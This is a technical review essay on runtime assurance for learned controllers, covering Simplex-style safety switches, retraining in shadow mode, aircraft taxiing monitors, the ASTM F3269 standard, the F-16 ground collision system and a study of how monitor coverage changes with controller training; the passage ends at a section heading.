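A state is recoverable if the shortest sensor reading is at least the safe distance plus the braking distance, plus 0.01 m in case part of an obstacle sits between two sensors. At top speed, this threshold is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m. At half that speed, the braking distance falls to 0.05 m and the threshold to 0.26 m.

The switch simulates the proposed command for one step and hands control to the backup controller if the resulting reading would be below the threshold. A rover heading straight for an obstacle at top speed covers 0.08 m in a step, so the backup controller takes over when the current reading is just under 0.49 m, while the state is still recoverable.

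To hand control back, Phan and colleagues require enough extra distance for five steps at top speed:

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 m

Between these thresholds, whichever controller is driving keeps driving. The backup controller brakes to a stop, then picks a safe direction at random, turns, and drives until the rover is far enough from everything. It checks the forward condition after each of its steps and stops again if necessary.

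Unlike the cart's fixed threshold, the rover's switching distance depends on its measured speed, so a faster approach simply makes it brake earlier. (The top speed still matters for handing control back.)

### Learning from commands that the rover never carried out

While the backup controller drives, the main controller runs in what Phan and colleagues call shadow mode. It keeps proposing commands, and a simulation works out what each would have done over the next time step. The learning algorithm then updates the main controller's network, once per step. When the main controller drives, its parameters stay fixed. The F-15's network, by contrast, changed while its output was moving the control surfaces.

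The reward is −20,000 for a command that would trigger the forward condition and +10,000 for one that reaches the target. Every other command loses 1 point plus 20 points for each metre between the rover and the target. The learning algorithm reuses the million examples left over from the controller's initial training, which makes the updates steadier. It also adds random variations to the proposed commands so that training covers more possibilities.

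Phan and colleagues found that penalizing a controller for its unrecoverable commands worked better than training it on the backup controller's commands. They compared the two approaches on the inverted pendulum, using two different learning algorithms. In one experiment, they replaced each unrecoverable command with the backup controller's command and trained on the replacement. In the other, they kept the unrecoverable command as a training example and attached a penalty. After a million time steps, the controllers trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained with penalties produced none. Presumably the replacements kept the mistakes out of the training data, so the controllers were never trained to avoid them.

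In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) took the other approach and replaced unsafe commands in the training data with the backup controller's. They found that learning was faster and steadier than with no backup, but they did not compare their method with penalties. Their controller also has other sources of information about danger, because it adds a learned correction to a fixed, physics-based command and earns reward for staying well inside the safe region. The best way to teach the controller is therefore unsettled, but the safety proof holds with either method.

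### What retraining improved

Phan and colleagues first trained the rover's controller for 5 million time steps. They then ran the full system from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup controller took over in 456 of these runs and drove for 70,974 time steps in total, which gave about 71,000 updates. It drove for an average of 156 steps, or nearly 16 seconds, in each of those 456 runs.

To measure the effect, they took the controller at four stages and ran each version, without the switch, from the same 1,000 starting positions. A run ended when the rover reached the target, when the controller proposed an unrecoverable command, or after 500 steps.

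| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the switch | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Average return (total reward per run) | −9,137 | −9,969 | −5,315 | −684 |

By the end, the controller was better on every line of this table, but it did not improve steadily. After 20,000 updates, it triggered the switch less often and reached the target slightly more often, but it also timed out more often, and its average return was lower than before retraining. Phan and colleagues do not explain the lower return, but the extra timeouts probably account for much of it. A rover that spends all 500 steps 5 m from the target loses about 50,500 points, more than twice the penalty for an unrecoverable command. The switch would still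 have kept the rover safe if someone had deployed the controller at that stage.

Each run stopped at the unrecoverable command, so the first line does not count collisions, and the experiment does not show how often the rover would have swerved in time or give a false-alarm rate.

Continuing the original training helped far less than retraining. After another 71,000 training steps, the rover reached only 668 targets, and after 3 million more it reached 879, with 78 runs that would have triggered the switch. According to Phan and colleagues, the difference arises because initial training starts from random positions, whereas retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary, where the controller has just made a mistake.

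Training, retraining and testing all used the same obstacle field, so the controller could have become good at avoiding those 12 obstacles in particular. Phan and colleagues report that the initial controller coped well, though not perfectly, with random fields, but they give no figures for the retrained one. They also report only one sequence of updates and leave statistical bounds on the improvement to future work. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of retraining can work, but it gives only a weak indication of how much another rover would gain.

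### An artificial pancreas with a poor controller

In a second simulation, the controller delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes to keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L. A pump can add insulin but not remove it, so the backup controller can only switch the pump off. A state is recoverable if glucose would not fall below 4 mmol/L after the pump stops.

Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained this controller so that it would make mistakes. The backup controller had to take over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the 9,600 that followed. In a separate test without the switch, the initial controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The average return rose from 824 to 2,402. (The paper gives the number of updates as 61, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers and one update for every backup step.)

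A controller that fails every time has a lot of room to improve, so these figures look more impressive than the rover's. The pendulum controller, which went from 976 failures in 1,000 runs to none, was also deliberately under-trained. The rover better shows how much retraining helps a controller that already works fairly well.

Phan and colleagues defend the under-training by rightly pointing out that a real patient may differ from the model used in training. But the switch also uses a model of the patient. If a patient's glucose falls further than the model predicts after the pump stops, the switch will act too late, and retraining the controller won't fix that. The proof also covers only low glucose, and switching the pump off does nothing to keep glucose below 11.

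### Does the model match the machine?

The rover's switch assumes a braking rate of 1.6 m/s², but a slippery floor can lower the real rate, as it did for the factory cart. At 1.2 m/s², a rover that starts braking from top speed 0.41 m from an obstacle stops 0.14 m away instead of 0.2 m. At half the assumed rate, it stops 1 cm away. The controller's commands did not cause this loss of clearance, and retraining would not reveal it, because the simulation that scores the commands uses the same wrong model.

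Damage can have the same effect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how the system moves, so that a switch designed for the intact system no longer works. Damare and colleagues subtract an allowance for error from their prediction, but it covers only the approximation in calculating one step ahead, not errors in their model of the machine.

Cao and colleagues relax the assumption further. Their model has a known part and an unknown remainder, and they assume only that the remainder doesn't change too sharply between nearby states. Under this assumption, their system calculates a new backup controller for the current state and a small region in which that controller is safe, usually in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. They tested the method on a simulated cart and pole with friction outside the range used in training. The system stayed within its safety limits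 at every stage they checked, while a pre-trained controller and one that kept learning without a backup both exceeded the limits.

They also ran it on a real four-legged robot. In the runs they show, including the first, the robot stayed within its limits on height, speed and heading. After 20 runs of 15 seconds each, they turned the backup off and found that the controller had learned to walk safely without it. Learning this from five minutes of practice on a real machine is notable, and much closer to deployment than Phan and colleagues' simulations. But they still assume a limit on the unknown remainder, and a new surface could push it past that limit.

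The backup controller in this design is also whatever the solver has just calculated, so engineers can no longer verify it once as a fixed program. Cao and colleagues mention that a Matlab solver found solutions more consistently, but they used a Python solver on the robot because exchanging data with Matlab would have added delay. An assessor would want to know what the robot does when no solution arrives.

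In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) say that Neural Simplex and similar designs assume a backup controller with assured safety, and that this assumption becomes problematic when the model is badly wrong. Their controller can learn from scratch on a real robot, again protected by a backup that adjusts to current conditions. This criticism comes from within the Simplex tradition, to which Sha belongs.

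### Can the switch see the whole state?

Phan and colleagues assume full observability: both controllers can access the system's complete state. They note that software can often reconstruct missing parts of the state from past states and commands, but that this is error-prone. The assumption dates back to the start of Simplex, when Sha and colleagues made it in 1995.

The rover's safety depends on what its 32 sensors can detect. At a distance of 0.41 m, the centres of two neighbouring beams are about 10 cm apart. With the beam width that Phan and colleagues assume, this leaves a gap of nearly 5 cm that neither beam covers. The gap does not matter in their simulation because the obstacles are at least 50 cm across. In an office, a rover could drive into a chair leg that fits in the gap, even if its switch worked as specified.

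The later designs have done little about this. Cao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues allow for unexpected movement by the machine, but they still assume the sensors report its state correctly. I expect this assumption to be the first of the four to fail outside the laboratory, since a wrong reading gives both the switch and the backup controller the wrong state.

### Where does a verified backup come from?

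The rover's recoverable region can be written in one line of algebra because stopping is always safe among obstacles that stand still. A moving obstacle could hit the stopped rover, and an aircraft cannot stop. With several machines, each backup controller also has to allow for what the others do. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* describes a version of Simplex in which each machine runs its own switch, and notes that safety then depends on the interactions between them.

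 The survey, published in 2026, calls this a substantially harder problem than checking the decisions of one machine.

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) object that much of the Simplex literature assumes a verified backup controller and a correct switch, which they call "very strong" assumptions. For many systems, no method can calculate the recoverable region exactly, so verification tools compute a smaller region that they can prove safe. The switch then intervenes more often than necessary.

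Their remedy is to do some of the proving during operation. When the controller proposes a command that would leave the known region, the backup controller takes over as usual, and the software then analyses the state the command would have led to. If it can prove that the backup controller would have been safe there, it adds that state to the region, and the switch lets a similar command through next time. If the proof fails, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region. The switch therefore changes in service, but each change needs its own proof first, and the proofs still depend on the model of the machine.

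*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) is also about building safe regions during operation, for Simplex designs with several candidate controllers.

### Does the switch act in time?

If the switch acts one step late at top speed, the rover travels another 8 cm and stops about 13 cm from the obstacle instead of 20. Mao and colleagues allow for delays in calculation, communication and motor response by placing the switching boundary inside the safe region. Cao and colleagues run both controllers all the time, so the backup controller's command is ready when the switch acts. Zheng and colleagues discuss predicting the system's possible future states with a method that fits within the available computing time.

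The controller itself can delay the switch if the two share a computer. The proof covers any command the controller issues, but not a program that uses up the processor or overwrites the switch's memory. Sha and colleagues guarded against both in 1995 by giving the application software its own memory space and the safety controller a higher priority. Retraining makes this precaution more important because it adds heavy calculation while the backup controller is driving. A simulation can easily miss the problem because simulated time can pause until the calculation finishes.

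Even a switch made in time can be too abrupt. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, give the example of a pacemaker that jumps from 65 to 120 beats a minute when it switches controllers, which could make the patient dizzy. On a small remote-controlled car, they instead blended the two controllers' commands and used learning to set the proportions. The car left the track 60 per cent less often than it did under the learned controller alone. The backup controller's proof does not cover blended commands, so they recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate some violations.

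## A taxiing aircraft and the standard for monitored functions

The rover's switch could read the rover's position and speed directly. A neural network that steers an aircraft from camera images has to estimate the aircraft's position, so the monitor needs another way to find that position. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built such a monitor with Boeing and other partners for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

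Boeing supplied TaxiNet, the neural network in the taxiing system. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A handwritten controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

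### Four monitors and three commands

Cofer's (2020) slides on the design, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay on the runway or taxiway, and it must not stop on the runway unnecessarily. A false alarm that stops the aircraft on the runway can itself create a hazard, because the aircraft is then in the way of others.

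Three of the four monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network. The fourth checks the network's input.

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity from the GPS signal to track the aircraft's position | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
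| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate | When GPS and vision are both unavailable |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft resume after a temporary slowdown or stop |

The GPS monitor needs correcting because small errors accumulate. A constant sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s would put its estimate 2 m out after 20 seconds and 4 m out after 40. The inertial monitor drifts faster. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would put its estimate 2 m out after 20 seconds but 8 m out after 40, because the error grows with the square of the time.

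A selector continually picks the monitor whose estimate has the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issues a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command based on where the aircraft is now and where it would stop if it braked. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

Collins generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the code meets them. The proof covers the decisions made from the estimates, but not the accuracy of the estimates. If one monitor is wrong and overconfident, the selector will choose it, whereas a vote among the three might reject it.

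The monitors can also fail together. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which analyses the same kind of taxiing system, lists obscured centreline markings as one cause of an aircraft leaving the runway. Without visible markings, the network and the vision monitor lose their reference, and the GPS monitor loses its correction.

Collins tested the design with networks that were deliberately trained badly. One, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases, but doesn't say how many runs, interventions or unnecessary stops there were. The tests therefore show that the design can catch this kind of defect, but they don't establish its coverage or false-alarm rate.

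DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on joint tests by Collins, Boeing, the University of California, Berkeley, and the contractor SGT, in a simulator and on a small test aircraft. In the live exercise, the safety software steered the aircraft around an obstacle and stopped it when the camera feed was noisy or obscured. DARPA credits the teams jointly, so these results provide little evidence about Collins's four monitors in particular. DARPA's programme manager said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing has since demonstrated learned taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

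### Confidence as a number

Choosing the most confident monitor means ignoring the outputs of the others. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) instead combines several sources of evidence about a taxiing aircraft into a running probability that it is within 2 m of the centreline.

Their statistical model divides the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within the 2 m limit. It calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each strip, using the network's estimates, the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier, a separate classifier that analyses the camera image, and a detector for unusual images. It also projects these probabilities about two seconds ahead. Asaadi and colleagues chose that period because an aircraft that has crossed the 2 m limit would take roughly that long to leave the runway.

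If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the system no longer treats the aircraft as safely on course. It combines this result with a simple model of the risk of leaving the runway, then commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Engineers used their judgement to set the threshold at 30 per cent, balancing the risk of leaving the runway against the drawbacks of stopping too often.

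Asaadi and colleagues tested the model on simulated taxi runs in conditions that neither it nor the steering network had been trained on. They compared using the model with trusting the network's estimate of the cross-track error.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Violations detected, network alone | Violations detected, with model | Safe positions accepted, network alone | Safe positions accepted, with model |
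|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

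The most striking result is in the fourth row. The network had trained only on clear days, and under an overcast sky it recognised just 1 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 m from the line. The model recognised 99 per cent of them, but it also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. In the last row, the model missed a fifth of the violations. The perfect scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many violations they are based on. All these figures measure only detection, and coverage also requires the aircraft to slow or stop in time.

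Asaadi and colleagues distinguish their measure from a monitor because it expresses confidence in a property and predicts ahead. It still functions as a monitor, however, and was learned from about 37,000 simulated images. They designed it to fall back on a uniform distribution when the observations differ from that data. If "uniform" means an equal probability for each strip, the two outer strips together get only 2/9, or 22 per cent, which is below the 30 per cent threshold. The model would then report that the aircraft was safely on course even if it had no information about the aircraft's position, and any caution would have to come from another part of the system.

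### What ASTM F3269 requires

Collins based its design on the 2017 edition of F3269, a standard from ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for many industries. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says it may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft.

The standard calls the part that engineers cannot fully verify the complex function. In the taxiing aircraft, this is the neural network. Four kinds of component surround it, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe from their work on the second edition:

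- The input manager receives data from trusted and untrusted sources, checks that they are valid and consistent, and passes on data that the other components can rely on.
- The safety monitor continuously evaluates the complex function, the larger system around it, or both. When it detects misbehaviour, it selects a recovery function.
- The switch carries out the monitor's selection.
- The recovery functions, the standard's term for backup controllers, keep the aircraft in a safe state. A human can serve as one.

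Only the complex function is exempt from full assurance. A monitor must meet the assurance level its function requires, and Nagarajan and colleagues write that this rule applies to all four kinds of component. According to ASTM's published summary, a safety assessment determines the level.

This is demanding for the taxiing aircraft, because the strict requirements would extend to the vision software that finds the centreline. Cofer's slides include the open question of whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are less complex to verify than the network. Comparing a position with a limit is easy to verify, but showing that a line detector can find worn paint on a wet taxiway may be nearly as hard as showing it for the network.

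In F3269, "coverage" means the set of operating conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. The developer lists the conditions in which the complex function is supposed to work and looks for gaps in coverage. For each gap, the developer must either add a monitor or recovery function or prohibit the complex function from operating there. For the taxiing aircraft, a taxiway with faded markings and poor GPS reception would be a gap once the inertial estimate had drifted too far.

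When a design has several monitors, they must give the switch a single, unambiguous selection, and the developer must provide clear rules for which monitor takes priority. The standard does not specify how to build the monitors, and it leaves the developer to choose safety margins that suit the aircraft. A developer can therefore follow the standard's architecture and still end up with a threshold that triggers the switch too late, unless tests or proofs for that particular design reveal the mistake.

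One appendix describes an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed up by an automatic recovery function and a pilot. The example illustrates the architecture but does not approve any such autopilot. Logan (2025), writing for the defence company Shield AI, describes a system with several monitors that the company is developing to comply with the standard's 2021 edition.

### The hope of changing the network without recertification

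Cofer's slides say the goal was for the FAA to accept monitors built to the standard as sufficient, so that developers could change the complex function and its avionics and sensors without recertifying the vehicle. The 2021 edition is more cautious. ASTM says it allows upgrades after certification in order to "minimize subsequent modifications to the certification or approval".

For this to work, the monitor's evidence has to be independent of the complex function the developers replace. The taxiing design meets this condition only in part. The GPS monitor can track the aircraft whichever network is steering, but the confidence monitor checks whether an image resembles the network's training data, so retraining on new images would mean updating and checking that monitor too. A new camera could affect the vision monitor, and through it the GPS monitor. Upgrading the sensors is therefore a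 much bigger change than upgrading the network alone.

The new network must also satisfy the monitor's assumptions, such as a maximum taxiing speed, and stay within the conditions that the monitors and recovery functions cover. Even then, the monitor may catch a smaller share of the new network's mistakes than it did of the old one's, as happened in a driving simulation. A proof that holds for every possible controller would remove this difficulty.

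### NASA's machine-checked proof

Slagel, White and colleagues worked on such a proof at NASA in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They used Plaidypvs, a tool built within the theorem prover PVS, which checks each step of a proof by computer. Plaidypvs handles systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions, and it allows part of the system to remain undefined, so the researchers could treat the main controller as a black box.

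Their model differs from Phan and colleagues' rover, whose switch checked every command before the rover carried it out. In NASA's version, the monitor takes samples, and the controller can do what it likes between them for up to τ seconds. Let S be the safety property, M the condition under which the main controller may keep control, and G a condition that makes it safe for the backup controller to take over. Slagel and colleagues proved that S always holds if three things are true:

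1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. From any safe state, S continues to hold while the main controller runs under a monitor that checks M at least every τ seconds, and M or G holds whenever that run ends.
3. From any state in which G holds, the backup controller keeps S true for as long as it runs.

If the system can hand control back, there is a fourth requirement: M must hold whenever the backup controller gives up control.

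The general proof covers any system that meets these requirements. An engineer still has to prove that a particular aircraft meets them, and the second requires some limit on what the controller can do in τ seconds. The main controller may be a black box, but the engineer has to know enough about the vehicle to establish that limit. All three of NASA's examples assume a limit on speed.

In one example, two drones fly towards each other along a city street. The backup controller moves one of them sideways with acceleration A, which takes √(2D/A) seconds to create a sideways separation of D. If neither drone flies faster than V, the main controller may keep control before the drones pass only while the gap between them is greater than

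D + 2V (τ + √(2D/A))

Suppose D is 20 m, V is 10 m/s and A is 2.5 m/s². The sideways move then takes 4 seconds. If the monitor samples every half second, the backup controller must take over at 110 m. If it samples once a second, the controller must take over at 120 m, because the drones can close another 10 m between samples.

In a second example, one drone follows another, and the work on the proof revealed a maximum sampling interval that the design needed in order to be safe. (The switching condition printed for this example requires a smaller gap when the monitor samples less often. That cannot be right, and is probably a misprint. An engineer who copied it from the paper would not get the guarantee that the computer checked.)

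These formulas do not allow for sensor error. If each drone's measured position could be off by 3 m, the 110 m threshold would have to rise to 116 m. The problem is harder for the taxiing aircraft because the errors in its GPS and inertial estimates grow with time. Engineers could use NASA's method to verify the aircraft's switching logic, but they would first need a reliable limit on those errors. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying such monitors in industrial systems.

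### The F-16's ground collision monitor

The first example in the 2021 standard's appendices is a ground collision avoidance system. The US Air Force has used one, called Auto GCAS, on the F-16 since 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and that the unverified controller it monitors is the human pilot.

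Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot can override it.

To avoid nuisance interventions, the system starts its recovery only "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, and an earlier recovery would interrupt manoeuvres they were about to complete safely. But the system depends on a GPS position and a terrain map, and a late recovery leaves little room for error in either.

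Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights during development, without a failure. If the test recoveries were independent and typical of those in service, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 560, with 95 per cent confidence. But test pilots set up those dives deliberately, so the system's service record is needed to judge whether it also works when a pilot is unconscious or disoriented in ordinary flying.

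AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count found. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because one is more recent. The system remains in service. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians maintaining its components in March 2026.

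Counting saves also involves judgement. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports three activations of the F-22's version of the system. The developers at Lockheed Martin considered one a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. EurAsian Times describes an event in which the pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when he got a warning at 1,540 feet, with about ten seconds left before impact at that rate. He recovered the aircraft himself, but the Safety Center called it a save because he was disoriented and had not realised how the aircraft was flying. That is plausible, but nobody can know what he would have done without the warning.

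Even with these doubts, the saves are strong evidence that a fixed monitor can rescue aircraft in real operations, which neither a simulation nor a proof can show. But we can't calculate the system's coverage from them without also knowing how many crashes it failed to prevent. AFRL says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16's controlled flights into terrain. Even if it had faced exactly 11 such hazards and prevented every crash, that record alone would be consistent with a true coverage as low as 76 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The number of saves also doesn't measure false alarms.

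The record also depends on who was flying. Auto GCAS has mostly rescued pilots who lost consciousness, became disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. A learned controller might dive at the ground for other reasons, at speeds and angles from which the system has never had to save a pilot.

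## A driving simulation in which a better driver weakened the monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli used a simulated car to measure how much a monitor's coverage depends on the controller it watches. They kept the monitor fixed and varied only how long the controller had trained. One version of the controller crashed less often than another when driving without the monitor, but more often with it.

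### Five drivers, one monitor

The experiment used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. The controller was a single neural network that converted sensor data directly into driving commands. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results over many trials. They saved a copy of the network at five stages of training, from stage 1 (least trained) to stage 5 (most trained).

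The monitor contained no machine learning. It used a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, while the controller relied on other sensors. The monitor used two consecutive lidar measurements to track objects and estimate how fast the car was closing on whatever was ahead. If the gap was too short for the car to stop in time, the monitor triggered the emergency brake.

Each version of the controller drove 2,400 trips, covering 150 starting points at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. Each trip led through 15 other places in the city and ended when the car arrived or crashed. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

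### Replaying the same trip

The simplest comparison, driving each trip once without the monitor and once with it, could have counted collisions avoided by chance as rescues. For example, if the monitor braked for no reason early in a trip, the car might reach the next junction a few seconds late and miss a pedestrian it would otherwise have hit.

Terrosi and colleagues avoided the problem by recording every command the controller gave on the first drive. They then replayed the trip with the monitor running but unable to brake until the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor then prevented the collision, they counted it as a rescue. Two seconds is a reasonable allowance because the car, at its top speed of 50 km/h, travels about 28 m in that time and needs about 14 m to stop with firm braking (7 metres per second squared), which leaves a second to react.

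One drawback of this method is that it counts every alert before the last two seconds as a false alarm, even a correct warning that comes half a second before that window. Another is that the monitor can prevent crashes but never cause them, whereas a real car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

The false alarms were frequent enough for this to matter. With twice as many vehicles, they rose from 0.4 per cent of time steps at stage 1 to 0.8 per cent at stage 5. At the simulation's ten steps a second, 0.8 per cent is about five alarm steps per minute of safe driving, although several consecutive steps may belong to one alarm.

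### The better driver in the worse car

The crash rate of the whole car depends on the controller's own crash rate and the monitor's coverage:

crash rate with monitor = crash rate without it × (1 − coverage)

The clearest comparison is between stages 2 and 5, the two best controllers.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, stage 2 | Same, stage 5 | Coverage, stage 2 | Coverage, stage 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, stage 2 | Same, stage 5 |
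|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, the stage 2 controller would have crashed 0.69 times per kilometre, and the monitor failed to prevent a quarter of those crashes:

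0.69 × 0.25 = 0.1725

The stage 5 controller would have crashed only 0.51 times per kilometre, but the monitor failed to prevent 40 per cent of those crashes:

0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204

Although the controller had improved by 26 per cent, the car had become 18 per cent worse. The same reversal appears at every traffic level, though it is very small in the lightest traffic.

A new controller makes the car worse whenever

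r_new × (1 − c_new) > r_old × (1 − c_old)

where r is the crash rate without the monitor and c is the coverage. Rearranged, this is

(1 − c_new) / (1 − c_old) > r_old / r_new

The car becomes worse only if the share of hazards that the monitor misses grows by a larger factor than the number of hazards shrinks. In the case above, the missed share grew by a factor of 1.6, from 0.25 to 0.40, while the number of hazards shrank by a factor of 1.35. Coverage could have fallen from 75 to about 66 per cent before the car became worse, but it fell to 60 per cent.

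A very good monitor has much less room for its coverage to fall. If coverage starts at 99 per cent and retraining halves the number of hazards, the car becomes less safe than before once coverage drops below 98 per cent. It would still be far safer than the simulated car, but the developers would have to notice a drop of one percentage point.

Training helped overall, and the monitored car crashed less at stage 5 than at stage 1 at every traffic level. But the improvement was uneven. Besides the reversal between stages 2 and 5, there was another between stages 3 and 4. With twice the pedestrians, the controller's own crash rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64 per kilometre, while the monitored car's rose from 0.204 to 0.218.

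Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may mean little. Each version drove 600 trips at each traffic level, with at most one crash per trip. The figure of 0.1725 is therefore based on no more than 150 crashes that the monitor failed to prevent, and the figure of 0.204 on no more than 240. With counts of that size, chance would produce a gap of 18 per cent about one time in ten. The gap in the average over all four levels is less likely to be due to chance, which would produce one as large about two times in a hundred if the trips were independent. The fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance.

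### What the old coverage figure would have predicted

Testing the controller and the monitor separately takes far less driving than testing them together, because crashes that neither prevents are much rarer than mistakes by the controller. If the monitor's coverage stayed the same, a developer could measure it once and then only count the mistakes of each new controller.

In this experiment, the shortcut would have predicted a lower crash rate when the rate actually rose. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the stage 2 car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with the monitor. Combining the stage 5 controller's own crash rate with the coverage measured at stage 2 gives a prediction of 0.107 for stage 5, about 31 per cent lower. The actual rate was 0.174, which is 13 per cent higher than at stage 2, so the prediction was 39 per cent too low.

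Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. This requirement removes much of a fixed monitor's appeal, at least when developers can only measure the monitor's coverage.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

Popov and Strigini had already worked out the theory in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010). One of their examples pairs a program that calculates the sine of a number with a simple checker. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is greater than 1, which no sine can be, or noticeably greater than the number itself.

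Suppose one version of the program has a bug that makes it return 1.3 for an input of 1.2, when the correct answer is 0.93. The checker catches this error every time, so its coverage is 100 per cent. Another version has a bug that makes it return 0.5 for the same input. That output breaks neither rule, so coverage is zero. The checker is the same in both cases and works as specified.

Popov and Strigini call this a partial checker because its specification doesn't cover every error, so it can miss some even if it is programmed perfectly. A complete checker's specification covers every error, so the checker misses one only if it was built incorrectly.

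The lidar monitor was partial in this sense. Suppose the controller's hazards fall into types, with p₁ the share of the first type and c₁ the monitor's chance of preventing a crash of that type. Then

coverage = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Retraining the driver changes the share of each hazard type, which can lower the monitor's coverage even if the monitor remains equally good at each type. For example, suppose that 80 of every 100 hazards arise when the car runs up behind a slower vehicle, and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of these crashes. In the other 20, something enters the car's path from the side, and the monitor prevents only 15 per cent. It prevents 72 + 3 = 75 crashes, so coverage is 75 per cent. If training then eliminates 50 hazards of the first type, the monitor prevents 27 + 3 = 30 of the remaining 50 crashes, and coverage drops to 60 per cent.

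But the car in this example has become safer, because 20 crashes now get past the monitor instead of 25. Removing hazards can lower the monitor's coverage, but the car becomes less safe only if the new controller also creates more hazards of the kind the monitor misses.

The measured rates imply that this happened. With twice as many vehicles, the crashes the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre between stages 2 and 5, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Terrosi and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a diagram in which training removes hazards the monitor would have handled and adds some it cannot. But they do not sort the crashes by type, so we can't tell from the experiment what the new hazards were. The stage 5 controller may have driven differently. It also got further along the routes before crashing, and the later parts may have contained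 junctions that earlier versions seldom reached.

### The Simplex proof and the missing quarter

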